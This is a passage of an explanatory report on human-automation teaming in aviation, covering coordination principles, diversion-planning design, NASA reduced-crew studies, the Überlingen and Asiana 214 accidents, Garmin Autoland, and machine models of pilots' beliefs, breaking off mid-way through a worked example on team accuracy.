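The participants need an agreement to work together, often unspoken, which the paper calls the Basic Compact. It commits them to put common aims ahead of some of their own, repair misunderstandings and signal before they drop out. For example, suppose Bob does not know the way home from a party and follows Alice's car. Alice has to slow down and avoid running traffic lights that would cut him off. If Bob recognizes a street and turns off without signaling, Alice may circle back to search for him.

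Teammates must also be able to predict one another. To plan a descent, a pilot needs a fair idea of what the other pilot will do. People become predictable to each other through long experience together, and airlines use standard procedures to make pilots who have just met predictable to each other too.

Directability means each teammate can change what the other is doing as conditions change. A captain can ask the first officer to stop working on a checklist and call the airline, and the first officer can get the captain to check the fuel.

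Finally, they need common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share. With enough of it, a relay runner can say "stick" and the next runner will reach back for the baton. Common ground wears away, so people have to keep checking it. During an Army exercise, the researchers watched a commander telephone a staff member to ask whether he had seen a change on a large shared display. The display showed the change, but not whether anyone had noticed it. Mode displays in cockpits have the same limitation.

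Automation often breaks the compact by giving no sign that it is having difficulty. If ice builds up unevenly on the wings, an autopilot can compensate until it reaches the limit of its control. The crew may then take over an aircraft that is suddenly hard to handle. A human first officer would probably have mentioned that the controls felt wrong.

The usual remedy is an alarm with a fixed threshold, but the right threshold depends on the situation, so the alarm tends to sound so early that it is a nuisance or too late to be much help. A machine that keeps adapting to its operator can also become harder for the operator to predict. All coordination takes time and attention, so a machine that reports everything would be a poor partner too.

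In 2004, Klein and colleagues judged that no automation in use or on the horizon could enter fully into such a compact. They thought machines might eventually take part as a novice or a young child does, interpreting language literally and anticipating poorly. Machines now handle language far better, but fluent speech does not enable an autopilot to detect that it is nearing its limit, which it must do before it can warn anyone.

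### Three properties applied to a diversion

Engineers need something more specific to build. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two properties to design in from the start: observability and directability. Johnson and his co-authors added predictability and required all three to work in both directions:

- **Observability.** Each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the team, task and surroundings, visible to the other. Each can also interpret the other's signals.
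- **Predictability.** Each party's actions are predictable enough for the other to rely on when planning.
- **Directability.** Each party can influence what the other does, through anything from a command to a warning.

Suppose a passenger on an airliner shows signs of a heart attack and the crew must choose an airport. Johnson and colleagues would first break the job into parts to find out which of the three properties the design needs and where. For each part, they would rate one party's ability to do it and the other's ability to help. The table applies their method to this case, with the machine doing the work and the pilots supporting it.

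| Part of the job | Machine's ability | What the pilots could add |
|---|---|---|
| List the airports within range | Reliable | Nothing needed |
| Check weather, runways and fuel | Usually reliable | A controller's report that a runway has just closed |
| Compare medical care near each airport | Partial | A doctor's advice about what the patient needs |
| Plan the route and descent | Reliable | A shortcut that the controller has offered |

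The medical comparison is a hard dependency because the machine cannot complete it alone, while the help with weather and routing is a soft dependency. The designers would then repeat the exercise with the pilots doing the work and the machine supporting them, since the better arrangement may differ between parts of the task.

For observability, the machine has to show which airports it considered, how old its weather data are and why it ranked one airport above another. It also has to register when the pilots have learned something about the patient or have already turned toward a different airport. Shively and his co-authors make the same point with a medical diversion in which the pilot may have more information than the machine about nearby hospitals and needs a way to enter it.

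To predict the machine's behavior, the pilots should know what would change its recommendation. If it switches every time the wind shifts, they cannot confidently brief the cabin crew or ask for a clearance. The machine can also plan better if it can predict that the pilots will get that clearance before they turn.

For directability, the pilots must be able to rule out an airport or change the priorities. Suppose that the machine scores each airport out of ten for flying time and for medical care, then combines the scores:

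total = (weight for time × time score) + (weight for care × care score)

Airport A is close but has only a small clinic, so it scores 9 for time and 4 for care. Airport B scores 6 for time and 9 for care. With weights of 0.7 for time and 0.3 for care, A ranks first with 7.5 to B's 6.9. If a doctor on board says that the patient needs a specialist unit, the pilots might set both weights to 0.5, which puts B first with 7.5 to A's 6.5. The machine could also influence the pilots, for example by warning them that B will be out of range in six minutes.

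The properties support one another. If the pilots could move the weights but not see the scores, they would be adjusting the machine blindly. A team needs only enough of each property to support the dependencies that matter. For example, a crew with a sick passenger and a busy radio does not need a full account of every rejected airport.

Johnson's institute used the method for its entry in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition in simulated disaster response, and finished first among 26 teams from eight countries. The result is encouraging, but a skilled group might have won with another method.

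### The synthetic teammate

Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Nancy Cooke and Christopher Myers gave a machine one of the three jobs in a simulated drone crew to study who volunteers information and when. They published the main results in 2018.

The crew had to photograph targets on the ground. A navigator planned the route and knew the restrictions at each point, a pilot controlled speed and altitude, and a photographer operated the camera. No one had all the information needed for a good picture. The navigator had to pass the restrictions to the pilot, and the pilot and photographer had to agree on a suitable height and speed. After taking a good picture, the photographer had to tell the pilot so that the aircraft could move on. They communicated only by text.

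The researchers compared three groups of ten teams. In the first group, the pilot was a "synthetic teammate", a program built on a computer model of human thinking. In the second, the pilot was a student as new to the task as the other two team members. In the third, the pilot was an experienced member of the research staff who shared and requested information at the right moments. Seventy students took part, and each team flew five missions of 40 minutes.

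Teams with the synthetic pilot scored about as well overall as the all-student teams, although they dealt with individual targets less efficiently. Teams with the experienced pilot did best. The researchers also counted how often team members "pushed" information by offering it before anyone asked, and how often they "pulled" it by asking. Pushing was associated with better teamwork. The synthetic pilot could ask for what it needed, but it was poor at anticipating what the others needed and pushed little information. Its human teammates also came to volunteer less, which suggests that one uncommunicative member can change how a whole team behaves.

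The teams with the experienced pilot suggest that the point applies beyond one program. The two students in those teams were as new to the task as everyone else, yet the team improved when the third member knew what to share and when. But that pilot was also better at flying the drone, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from communication. The synthetic pilot also understood only a narrow range of language. A current model would converse much better, though it would still need to work out when a busy photographer wants to hear from it.

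### NASA's reduced-crew simulations

NASA took up teaming while studying whether an airliner could fly with one pilot on board and help from the ground. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes six experiments that the agency ran up to about 2018.

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 two-pilot crews | Crews flew together and in separate places | When apart, pilots seemed less sure who was doing what |
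| 2 | 18 two-pilot crews | Separated crews had displays of each pilot's role, shared charts and video | With the role displays, crews shared more information relevant to decisions |
| 3 | 35 airline pilots | Some ground pilots had followed the flight before helping; others joined without preparation | No difference in performance |
| 4 | 5 dispatchers and 5 pilots | Operators watched many aircraft and used a tool that recommended diversion airports | They found it useful, but some could not tell what it was prioritizing |
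| 5 | 4 dispatchers and 2 pilots | Ground station with and without teaming features | They preferred the features and had less workload |
| 6 | 12 airline pilots | Cockpit with and without teaming features | They preferred the features, but ratings of situation awareness, workload and trust did not differ |

In the first experiment, the separated pilots could not see the nods and glances that pilots use to acknowledge each other, so they no longer knew whether the other pilot was entering an altitude or had already entered it. The designers addressed this loss of observability by displaying who had which job.

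The machine had a similar problem in the fourth experiment. One participant was unsure whether the diversion tool was favoring weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgment. The machine's voice system also talked over the operator and the pilot.

NASA then added features modeled on CRM. The operator could call one of 13 "plays", each a prepared plan for a type of problem. The play loaded suitable weights into the diversion tool and displayed a checklist, with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. Sliders showed the weights, and the operator could move them to see how the recommendations changed. The automation never carried out a diversion itself. In the fifth experiment, operators used these features while following about 30 aircraft and handling six diversions in 50 minutes.

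A play is a simple kind of working agreement, a package of goals, procedures and duties that people and automation can settle in advance. Shively and colleagues describe agreements with conditions. For example, the automation might follow a route by itself but ask the pilot to confirm if it detects a hazard, or it might suggest a new route only if the saving in cost or risk passes a set threshold. Such an agreement could give a machine like the synthetic pilot a rule for when to offer information unprompted, though someone would have to choose the threshold.

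The results are modest. Only six people took part in the fifth experiment. In the cockpit, pilots said that the tools made diversions easier and reduced their workload, but the ratings showed no difference in workload. Battiste and colleagues conclude that the features lead people to trust automation more when they should and less when they should not, but the cockpit ratings do not support this because they showed no difference in trust. The studies show that professionals can use plays and adjustable weights and like them, but do not establish whether crews make better decisions with them.

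### Prototypes and requirements since 2025

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, describes a more advanced diversion assistant, a prototype that negotiates with the crew over where to land. It considers runway length, fuel and passengers' connecting flights, while the crew remain in charge. A second prototype directs a startled pilot's attention to the instruments that matter, because a sudden shock can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. A third, for remote control towers, can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them.

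These assistants differ in who starts an exchange and what happens if the person does not reply, so one rule would not work for all of them. The paper instead offers 165 requirements in eight areas, from design to the readiness of the organization. Its author reports that the approach was acceptable to the design teams and scaled across the three prototypes. These findings support using the requirements as a design checklist, but they do not show how crews perform with the finished systems.

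Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, collected 361 requirements from 14 sources, including NASA and FAA standards. They kept only those that involved interdependence, such as coordinated roles or shared decisions, and left out general rules for using a robot. The line between a team and a person using a machine is hard to draw, even for specialists with a written definition. It was one of the main causes of disagreement between the two researchers who extracted the requirements, although they initially agreed 87% of the time.

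They sorted the requirements into six categories and 21 subcategories. They then tested the scheme on another 448 requirements and could classify 412 of them (92%). Engineers can use it to find gaps in a specification. For example, a design might cover what the robot reports but not how the human can redirect it. But a complete specification may still describe a poor team. Neogi and colleagues found little research that would let designers fully predict the effects of changing the roles of people and machines, especially in situations nobody planned for.

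### Überlingen: two instructions and no common rule

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Tupolev carried 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and the Boeing had two pilots. One controller in Zurich was handling the traffic from two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled part of his conflict-warning system and the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him.

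Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance device that works independently of air traffic control. When two of these devices detect a likely collision, they exchange signals so that one instructs its crew to climb and the other instructs its crew to descend.

The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, its TCAS instructed the crew to climb, while the Boeing's instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew had already started down. One of them pointed out the instruction to climb, but another answered that the controller was sending them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

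The two devices had coordinated correctly with each other, but neither could take account of the controller's instruction. The controller's screen did not show what TCAS had told the crews. The Boeing's pilots reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller was busy with another aircraft and missed the report. The controller and the devices could not observe, predict or redirect each other, so all three of Johnson's properties were missing.

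A shared rule about which instruction to follow could have made up for this. Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU) found in its 2004 report that the international rules and the operators' and manufacturer's manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, while the Boeing's crew had learned to follow TCAS. Either rule might have worked if both crews had used it, but following different rules sent them toward each other. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS.

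In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS maneuver, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the crew report that the conflict is over. TCAS gets priority because the devices on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions to send them in opposite directions and update their measurements faster than a controller's radar, though this doesn't make TCAS the better judge of traffic in general.

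Engineers also changed the software. Version 7.1 is better at detecting when one aircraft is not following its instruction, and can then reverse the instructions while there is still time. It relies less on the assumption that the other crew will comply, which failed over Überlingen. The European Union required version 7.1 on existing airliners from December 2015.

The problem has been harder to fix for controllers. Some control centers now receive TCAS instructions automatically, but elsewhere controllers learn of them only when a pilot has time to report them. Until then, a controller may be giving directions that the crew has correctly stopped following.

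## Mutual understanding between human and machine

Before the Überlingen collision, the controller could see both aircraft but did not know what instructions TCAS had given their crews. A person and a machine can have the same information about an aircraft and still have wrong information about each other. Researchers use several overlapping terms for the knowledge that people and machines have of each other.

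### Five kinds of knowledge

| Term | What it covers | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | What is happening, what it means and what comes next | A pilot does not notice that the aircraft is slowing down |
| Mental model of the machine | How the machine works | A pilot thinks that the autothrottle controls speed in every mode |
| Shared mental model | The task and each member's part in it, understood similarly enough for team members to predict one another | Each pilot expects the other to call out the airspeed |
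| Common ground | What both parties know, and know that they both know | Both pilots have read about a runway change, but neither is sure that the other has |
| Theory of mind | What someone else believes, wants or intends | A first officer wrongly assumes that the captain has seen a warning |

Situation awareness can change within seconds, while a mental model develops slowly and stays in long-term memory. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the research, describes mental models as simplifications that people use because the full system is too complex. These simplifications can be useful without being accurate. For example, some people press a calculator's "clear" key many more times than necessary and still get the right answer.

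Teammates can share a mental model without all knowing the same things. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova et al., 2025) contrasts shared situation awareness, in which everyone has a common picture, with distributed awareness, in which each member has part of it. Distributed awareness is more realistic in a cockpit, because no pilot can follow everything a computer measures. But the pilot then has to know which part of the picture the computer has.

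Common ground requires both shared information and each party's knowledge that the other has it. For example, two colleagues who read the same email separately have the same information, but if they read it together, each also knows that the other has read it and can act on that.

Theory of mind includes recognizing that another person's belief is false. In a classic test, a child watches someone put a toy in a box and leave the room. Another person then moves the toy to a basket. A child who passes predicts that the first person will look in the box.

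Two pilots might both know that the runway is wet, while each wrongly believes that the other has asked the tower how well aircraft are braking on it.

### Writing down beliefs about beliefs

A simple notation helps to keep these cases apart. Let *p* stand for "the autothrottle is controlling the airspeed":

- B(crew, *p*) means that the crew believe *p*.
- B(crew, not *p*) means that they believe *p* is false.
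- not B(crew, *p*) means only that they do not believe *p*. They may never have thought about it.
- B(machine, B(crew, *p*)) means that the machine represents the crew as believing *p*.

For a machine, B means only that it holds a representation that can affect what it does. To detect that the crew are wrong about the autothrottle, it needs two such representations:

B(machine, not *p*) and B(machine, B(crew, *p*))

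Ordinary cockpit systems have many representations of the first sort, about the aircraft, and almost none of the second, about the crew's beliefs.

### Asiana 214

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, was approaching San Francisco in good weather. The pilot flying was in training on the 777, while an instructor monitored and a third pilot observed.

According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster. But the autopilot's target altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots noticed the change.

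At 500 feet, the airspeed had just fallen to 137 knots, the correct speed for the approach. But the engines were still idling, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when it needed about 700. Under the airline's procedures, the crew should have abandoned the landing. At about 200 feet they realized they were low and slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. The aircraft hit a seawall and broke apart, killing three passengers.

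The pilot flying told investigators he believed the autothrottle was "always working", even in HOLD, according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013). The other two pilots also thought it should have maintained the selected speed. Reading HOLD on the mode display might therefore not have corrected them, because a pilot with the wrong mental model could still have expected the autothrottle to add thrust.

The belief was nearly true. In some other conditions, a 777's autothrottle does start working by itself when the speed gets too low. It would also have resumed controlling speed if both pilots' flight directors, which display steering cues, had been off at the same time. Some Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching both off before turning one back on. The NTSB found that the two were never off together on Flight 214.

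The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the crew's mishandling of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately, which made such a mistake more likely. Experience does not reliably prevent this kind of error. In 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam after a faulty altimeter reading caused its autothrottle to reduce thrust to idle. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737. In a human-factors report on that accident, Dekker (2023) argues that standard industry training does not help crews build an adequate mental model of how the automation works and how subtle failures affect it.

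The crew of Asiana Flight 214 believed the autothrottle was controlling the plane's airspeed, but it was in HOLD mode and was not. The aircraft's systems registered the mode but had no representation of what the crew believed.

### What a machine could have told the crew

A machine could have inferred the crew's mistake from their actions and inaction. They had selected an approach speed, so they presumably wanted to keep it. The aircraft was slowing toward that speed with its engines idling and its autothrottle in HOLD, a mode that would not add thrust. Nobody had moved the levers or mentioned the problem. A crew who knew about the mode would probably have acted, so these pilots either had not noticed the falling speed or expected the autothrottle to deal with it.

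A useful message would have been "Autothrottle not holding speed. Add thrust." A plain low-speed warning would have left the pilots believing that the autothrottle was holding speed, and they might have waited for it to respond. At 1,200 feet per minute, an aircraft descends 300 feet in 15 seconds, so a warning at 500 feet would have given the crew about 15 seconds more than they had after noticing the problem at 200 feet.

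The message leaves out flight level change and the flight directors because there would be no time to explain them. In *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, Scali and Macredie propose that machines switch to a more abstract description when events speed up. For example, a machine navigator might normally give a driver the position of every stop, but under pressure give only the next stop and the areas where the others are concentrated. The driver would have to practice with both descriptions beforehand. Scali and Macredie had not yet tested this proposal.

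An audible alarm would be a simpler remedy, since the machine would not have to model anyone's beliefs. KQED reports that Asiana wanted one to sound whenever the autothrottle changed to a setting that no longer maintained speed. The airline had an interest in blaming the design, but US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. An alarm would probably have been enough on Flight 214. However, the autothrottle also enters HOLD during normal flight, including on takeoff, so pilots might learn to ignore the sound. Modeling beliefs becomes more useful when there are too many possible misunderstandings to give each its own alarm.

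### A logic of what pilots know

Seth Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe tried to analyze such accidents with a formal "agent safety logic". It uses K(P) for "the pilot knows P" and B(P) for "the pilot believes P". Anything the pilot knows must be true, but a belief can be false. A third operator connects actions with the conditions that make them safe.

They applied it to Air India Flight 855, which crashed into the sea off Bombay in 1978. The captain's attitude indicator wrongly showed the aircraft banking to the right, so he rolled it steeply to the left. Let P be "all the attitude indicators show a steep right bank". The argument goes as follows:

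1. P was false, because only the captain's indicator showed a right bank. He therefore did not know P: not K(P).
2. He rolled left. The logic assumes that a rational pilot acts only if he believes he knows that the action is safe, which here gives B(K(P)).
3. Nobody believes both a statement and its opposite, so he did not believe that he lacked this knowledge: not B(not K(P)).
4. People believe whatever they know, so he did not know that he lacked it: not K(not K(P)).

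The captain therefore lacked "negative introspection", the ability to know what one does not know. Ahrenbach and Goodloe found the same failure in three other accidents and recommended improving pilots' negative introspection.

Alves and colleagues reproduced the argument with proof-checking software. The proof was valid, but they found it unconvincing because nothing in the formulas connects the action with P. If P were the false statement "today is Christmas Day", the same proof would attribute the crash to the captain's ignorance of the date.

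They also objected to the choice of rules. Standard logics of knowledge include negative introspection, but this one omits it, and its absence is then blamed for accidents. Adding it back does not help, because another unusual rule says that anyone who believes P also believes that they know P. Together, the two rules imply that every belief is knowledge, so nobody could be mistaken.

Alves and colleagues' own explanation of Air India 855 is simpler. The captain had a false belief (B(P) and not P) and acted on it without checking enough of the other instruments. In two of the other accidents, the pilots knew that their instruments were faulty but still could not fly safely without reliable air data. To address a false belief like the captain's, Alves and colleagues would have the machine compare instruments, remove the source of the belief or challenge the pilot's action.

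They suggested modeling the aircraft as a set of states and the pilot's beliefs as separate variables that may not match those states. Software can then search for sequences in which a mismatch leads to danger. In a highly simplified model of Air France 447, the search found a sequence in which the pilot notices that the autopilot has disconnected but still believes that stall protection is on, and pulls back on the stick. They considered both approaches too preliminary to recommend or reject.

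Alves and colleagues concluded that engineers analyzing autonomous systems would need explicit models of pilots' beliefs, and that the systems themselves might need them too. They saw little value, however, in modeling what pilots believe about their own knowledge.

### Autoland: a machine wrong about its crew

On Flight 214, the crew were wrong about the machine, but the machine was wrong about the crew when Garmin's Autoland landed the King Air in Colorado on December 20, 2025. The aircraft was climbing through 23,000 feet, with two pilots and no passengers aboard, when it lost cabin pressure. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying both pilots immediately put on their oxygen masks. The aircraft's emergency descent system and Autoland then engaged automatically.

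On the way to an airport near Denver, Autoland broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, although both pilots were conscious. According to The Air Current, the operator said the pilots had deliberately left Autoland on because the situation was complex. The pilots had not spoken publicly, so this explanation comes from their company. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of them talking on the radio, which supports the claim that they were not incapacitated.

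The pilots could fly the aircraft and believed they could, but the broadcast implied that they could not. Both the pilots and Autoland were responding to a loss of cabin pressure by descending and landing, so they did not conflict over what the aircraft should do.

The mistake arose because Garmin designed Autoland for pilots who could do nothing and spent less time considering what conscious pilots might want. Autoland can engage after the emergency descent system has been active for some time. Conscious pilots who had decided to use that system would leave it on, just as unconscious pilots would, so a lack of input alone does not show whether the pilots are conscious.

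The machine could have asked the pilots whether they were conscious. Alves and colleagues' requirements for a machine crew member include checking whether the human crew are responsive and telling them when it takes control on the assumption that they are not. With a prompt such as "Press to confirm you are awake", the machine could have broadcast "automatic landing, pilots conscious" instead and continued to land without misleading air traffic control.

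Assuming that the pilots are incapacitated is still safer than wrongly assuming that they are awake. A 1999 Learjet accident inspired Autoland. The cabin lost pressure, and the pilots did not respond to controllers for nearly four hours before the crash. In Colorado, wrongly assuming that the pilots were incapacitated did less harm. A recording suggests that they could talk only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled Autoland.

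### Three kinds of disconnect

Bearman, Paletz and colleagues (2010), in *The breakdown of coordinated decision making in distributed systems*, studied how pilots and air traffic controllers lose a common understanding, using incident reports. They then looked for the same patterns in transcripts from Apollo 13, the Moon mission that had to return early after an explosion. They sorted the differences, which they called disconnects, into three types:

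- **Operational.** One party acts differently from what the other expects, or their plans do not match. For example, a pilot expects the machine to continue descending, but it levels off.
- **Informational.** The parties have different information. For example, the pilot knows that a runway has closed, but the machine does not.
- **Evaluative.** The parties have the same information but judge it differently. For example, both have the same weather data, but only the pilot thinks that the storm is safe to cross.

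Evaluative disconnects were significantly harder to resolve. Supplying a missing fact can often settle an informational disconnect, and stating the plan clearly can settle an operational one. In an evaluative disconnect, both parties may already have the same weather data, so repeating it does not help. They have to find out why they weigh it differently, and may discover that they mean different things by "safe".

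A later study of three Australian wildfires, *Breakdowns in coordinated decision making at and above the incident management team* (Bearman, Grunwald and colleagues, 2015), found the opposite pattern. Teams resolved 10 of 11 evaluative disconnects, but only 3 of 41 informational and 5 of 32 operational ones. A commanding officer made the decision in every resolved evaluative case. Pilots and controllers share authority, so neither can settle a disagreement as easily.

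A higher-ranking team member can end a disagreement without changing anyone's mind or reaching the right answer. For example, a pilot who can always overrule the machine may settle evaluative disconnects with it quickly but still get a bad outcome. The wildfire results also show that teams can leave simpler disconnects unresolved, often because people do not realize that someone else lacks information or has a different plan.

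A false belief that everyone shares is not a breakdown under this scheme. The three pilots on Asiana 214 agreed about the autothrottle, so better agreement among them would not have helped.

### Explaining and persuading

Much research on explainable AI assumes that the listener is neutral. Alves and colleagues call such a person a "blank slate", someone who only needs to learn how the machine reached its recommendation. A pilot may instead have a firm but mistaken view and interpret new evidence to fit it.

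On Air India 855, the captain said that his attitude indicator had "toppled", or failed. The other pilot said that his had toppled too, but it was working and correctly showed the steep left bank that the captain had commanded. The flight engineer tried unsuccessfully to direct the captain's attention to other instruments.

The arithmetic of belief shows why more data may not be enough. In Bayes' rule, new evidence changes the odds of a belief as follows:

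new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose a pilot is 95% sure that the aircraft is banking right, which gives odds of 19 to 1. An independent instrument shows a left bank, a reading ten times as likely if the aircraft is banking left. The odds fall to 1.9 to 1, so the pilot should still think a right bank is more likely. A second independent instrument with the same reading lowers the odds to 0.19 to 1, and the pilot should now think a left bank is more likely. But if the pilot thinks all the instruments have failed, the readings are equally likely either way, and the odds stay at 19 to 1.

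To persuade such a pilot, the machine has to address the pilot's reason for rejecting the evidence. It might say, "Two independent indicators show a left bank. Only yours disagrees." To do this, the machine needs some idea of what the pilot believes and why. Alves and colleagues note that it may need to understand where the pilot thinks they are and how they think they got there.

In an emergency, the pilot and the machine may not have time to resolve different interpretations of events. One proposal is therefore for the machine to tell the pilot throughout the flight how it is interpreting events, so that differences appear early.

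### Measuring shared understanding

Researchers cannot observe mental models directly. In simulators, they often measure situation awareness with Mica Endsley's SAGAT technique, in which they pause the task and ask questions such as "What is your airspeed?" They cannot use this technique during real tasks that cannot be paused, such as landing a plane. Researchers can also interview people, give them questionnaires, or infer what they think from their actions and eye movements.

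The Pathfinder tool is more specific to mental models. People rate how closely pairs of concepts are related, and the software turns the ratings into a network of the strongest links. A score called C measures how similar two networks are. For each concept, it divides the number of concepts linked to it in both networks by the number linked to it in either, then averages the results.

Suppose one pilot links "autothrottle" to airspeed, thrust levers and flight director, while another links it to airspeed, thrust levers and HOLD. They share two of the four distinct links, so this concept scores 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, where 1 is a perfect score. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes research in which teams with more similar mental models made fewer errors and their members better anticipated each other's need for information.

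But networks can be similar and still be inaccurate. If the three Asiana pilots had rated the same concepts, they might have scored high on similarity while sharing the same mistake. Researchers therefore also need to compare each network with a correct description of the system.

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* identifies more general problems. Researchers can find only what they think to ask about, and asking a question may change the answer. For instance, asking an operator how trustworthy a machine is could make the operator more suspicious of it. The review found that different fields use different terms for similar ideas and that there is still no effective way to measure mental models shared by people and AI. A machine cannot simply fill in the same ratings as its teammates, because its answers might not reflect the representations that guide its actions. These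 problems make it hard to compare studies that claim to have improved "shared understanding".

### Machines that model their users

Some recent systems try to infer a human teammate's beliefs as they work together. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, tested a robot in a simulated house where someone had moved most of the objects while the owner was out. The robot followed the returning owner and kept two maps, one of where it had detected the objects and another of where the owner probably believed they were. It updated the second map by estimating what the owner could see along the way. It could then report only the misplaced objects that mattered for a task such as cooking.

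The researchers measured errors as distances. If the owner thinks the only kettle is on the stove but the robot's map of the owner's beliefs puts it on a table two meters away, the error for the kettle is two meters. They also compared the owner's beliefs and the robot's own map with the real house, which made it possible to tell whether the robot was wrong about the owner or about the world.

The method estimates where people are looking from the direction of their body and assumes that they notice whatever is in view, which would be a weakness in a cockpit. It would have counted the Asiana pilots as knowing about HOLD because the display was in front of them. Even if they had read the word, the method would not have detected that they misunderstood it.

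*MindHelper* (2026) also tests whether a household robot can detect false beliefs, but the robot has to stay silent until a false belief prevents the person from finishing a task. In one example, the robot fetches an apple from the refrigerator only after David has failed to find it where he expected. Waiting prevents unnecessary interruptions and does little harm in a kitchen, but on Flight 214, waiting until the false belief caused visible trouble would have left only seconds to act.

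Other systems track a person's mental state without identifying particular beliefs. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) adjusts guidance in a virtual-reality cockpit to the pilot's cognitive state and performance. A case study with eight pilots gave early evidence that it helped manage their mental load. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) uses the body's responses to detect poor awareness, which is hard to measure in real time. These signals could help determine when a machine should speak, but they may not reveal a specific false belief, since a calm, alert pilot can still be wrong about the autothrottle.

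A machine can also show people what it has inferred about them. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, analyzed results from 279 people who played a game with a software agent. The person walked to one of several workstations while the agent tried to work out which one and bring the right tool. Each time the person moved away from a station, the agent multiplied its probability by 0.05 and then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. With two equally likely stations, one step away from the second would give:

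probability of the first = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.952

This is just above 0.95, the threshold at which the agent committed to a goal. Some players could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, some could check by pressing a button, and others could not see this information. The three groups did not differ significantly in number of steps, speed or overall satisfaction. In written comments, players who could always see the agent's inferences more often described trying to influence it. The display seems to have changed how they thought about the game without improving their results, perhaps because they could already learn enough from the agent's movements.

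### Do machines have to understand?

A natural objection is that none of these machines really understands anyone, because a robot can store "David thinks the apple is on the table" without ever experiencing a thought or caring what David thinks.

On a functional view, a machine teammate must track what a person believes well enough to notice a mismatch and help repair it, but it does not need a human mind. Researchers can test this ability by keeping the aircraft's condition the same and changing only the crew's beliefs.

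During a simulated approach with the autothrottle in HOLD and the speed still safe, one pilot might say, "It's in HOLD, I'll control the thrust," while another in the same situation might say, "The autothrottle has the speed." A machine that tracks pilots' beliefs should correct the second pilot and let the first continue. A machine that gives both the same warning may still be useful, but it is responding only to the aircraft's state.

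Passing this test once would not be enough, because the machine might only be reacting to certain words. Engineers would have to vary the wording and include pilots who reveal their beliefs only through their actions. They would also need silent pilots, some who understand the situation and some who do not. Autoland treated silence as evidence of incapacity and was wrong. A good machine should recognize when the evidence fits more than one belief and, if there is time, ask the pilot.

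*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) questions whether machines need theory of mind and argues that designers should instead help people and machines adapt to each other. In a 2024 study it cites, giving an agent theory of mind did not significantly improve team performance, but helping people understand the agent did. Two-way communication sometimes made performance worse, and participants reported a heavier workload. These results caution against adding belief tracking for its own sake, but they do not show that it is useless when a pilot has a dangerous false belief that the machine has the information to correct.

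People's ability to model the machine matters too. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) examined users' conversations with AI for signs of theory of mind, such as tracking beliefs, inferring goals and considering another perspective. Users who showed more of these signs benefited more from working with AI, and the estimated benefit for those who showed none was close to zero. This does not prove that theory of mind caused the benefit, because people who are good at it may also give clearer instructions.

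## Why a better machine does not always make a better team

If two people can get very different results from the same AI, the skill of the machine cannot be the only thing that determines how well a team performs. An airline could even replace one machine copilot with another that makes fewer mistakes and end up with a less safe crew. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A team's result depends on who acts in which case.
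2. Who acts depends on how well the person and the machine predict each other.
3. Events that nobody foresaw make up much of the remaining risk, and people now do most of the recovering from them.
4. Tests of the machine alone measure none of this.

The first two steps hold up better than the last two, which claim more than the evidence supports.

### Two machines and 1,000 decisions

Suppose a person and a machine make 1,000 decisions together. Machine A is right in 900 of them. Its 100 errors all fall within a class of 150 cases that the person can recognize, such as landings in a strong crosswind. The person, who is right 85% of the time, takes over that class. Machine A makes no errors in the other 850 cases, so the team scores:

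850 + (0.85 × 150) = 977.5

The manufacturer then replaces A with machine B, which is right in 950 cases. B makes half as many errors, but they are scattered, so the person cannot tell where to expect them. If the person always follows B, the team scores 950. If the person keeps the old habit of taking over the 150 cases, it scores:

(0.95 × 850) + (0.85 × 150) = 935

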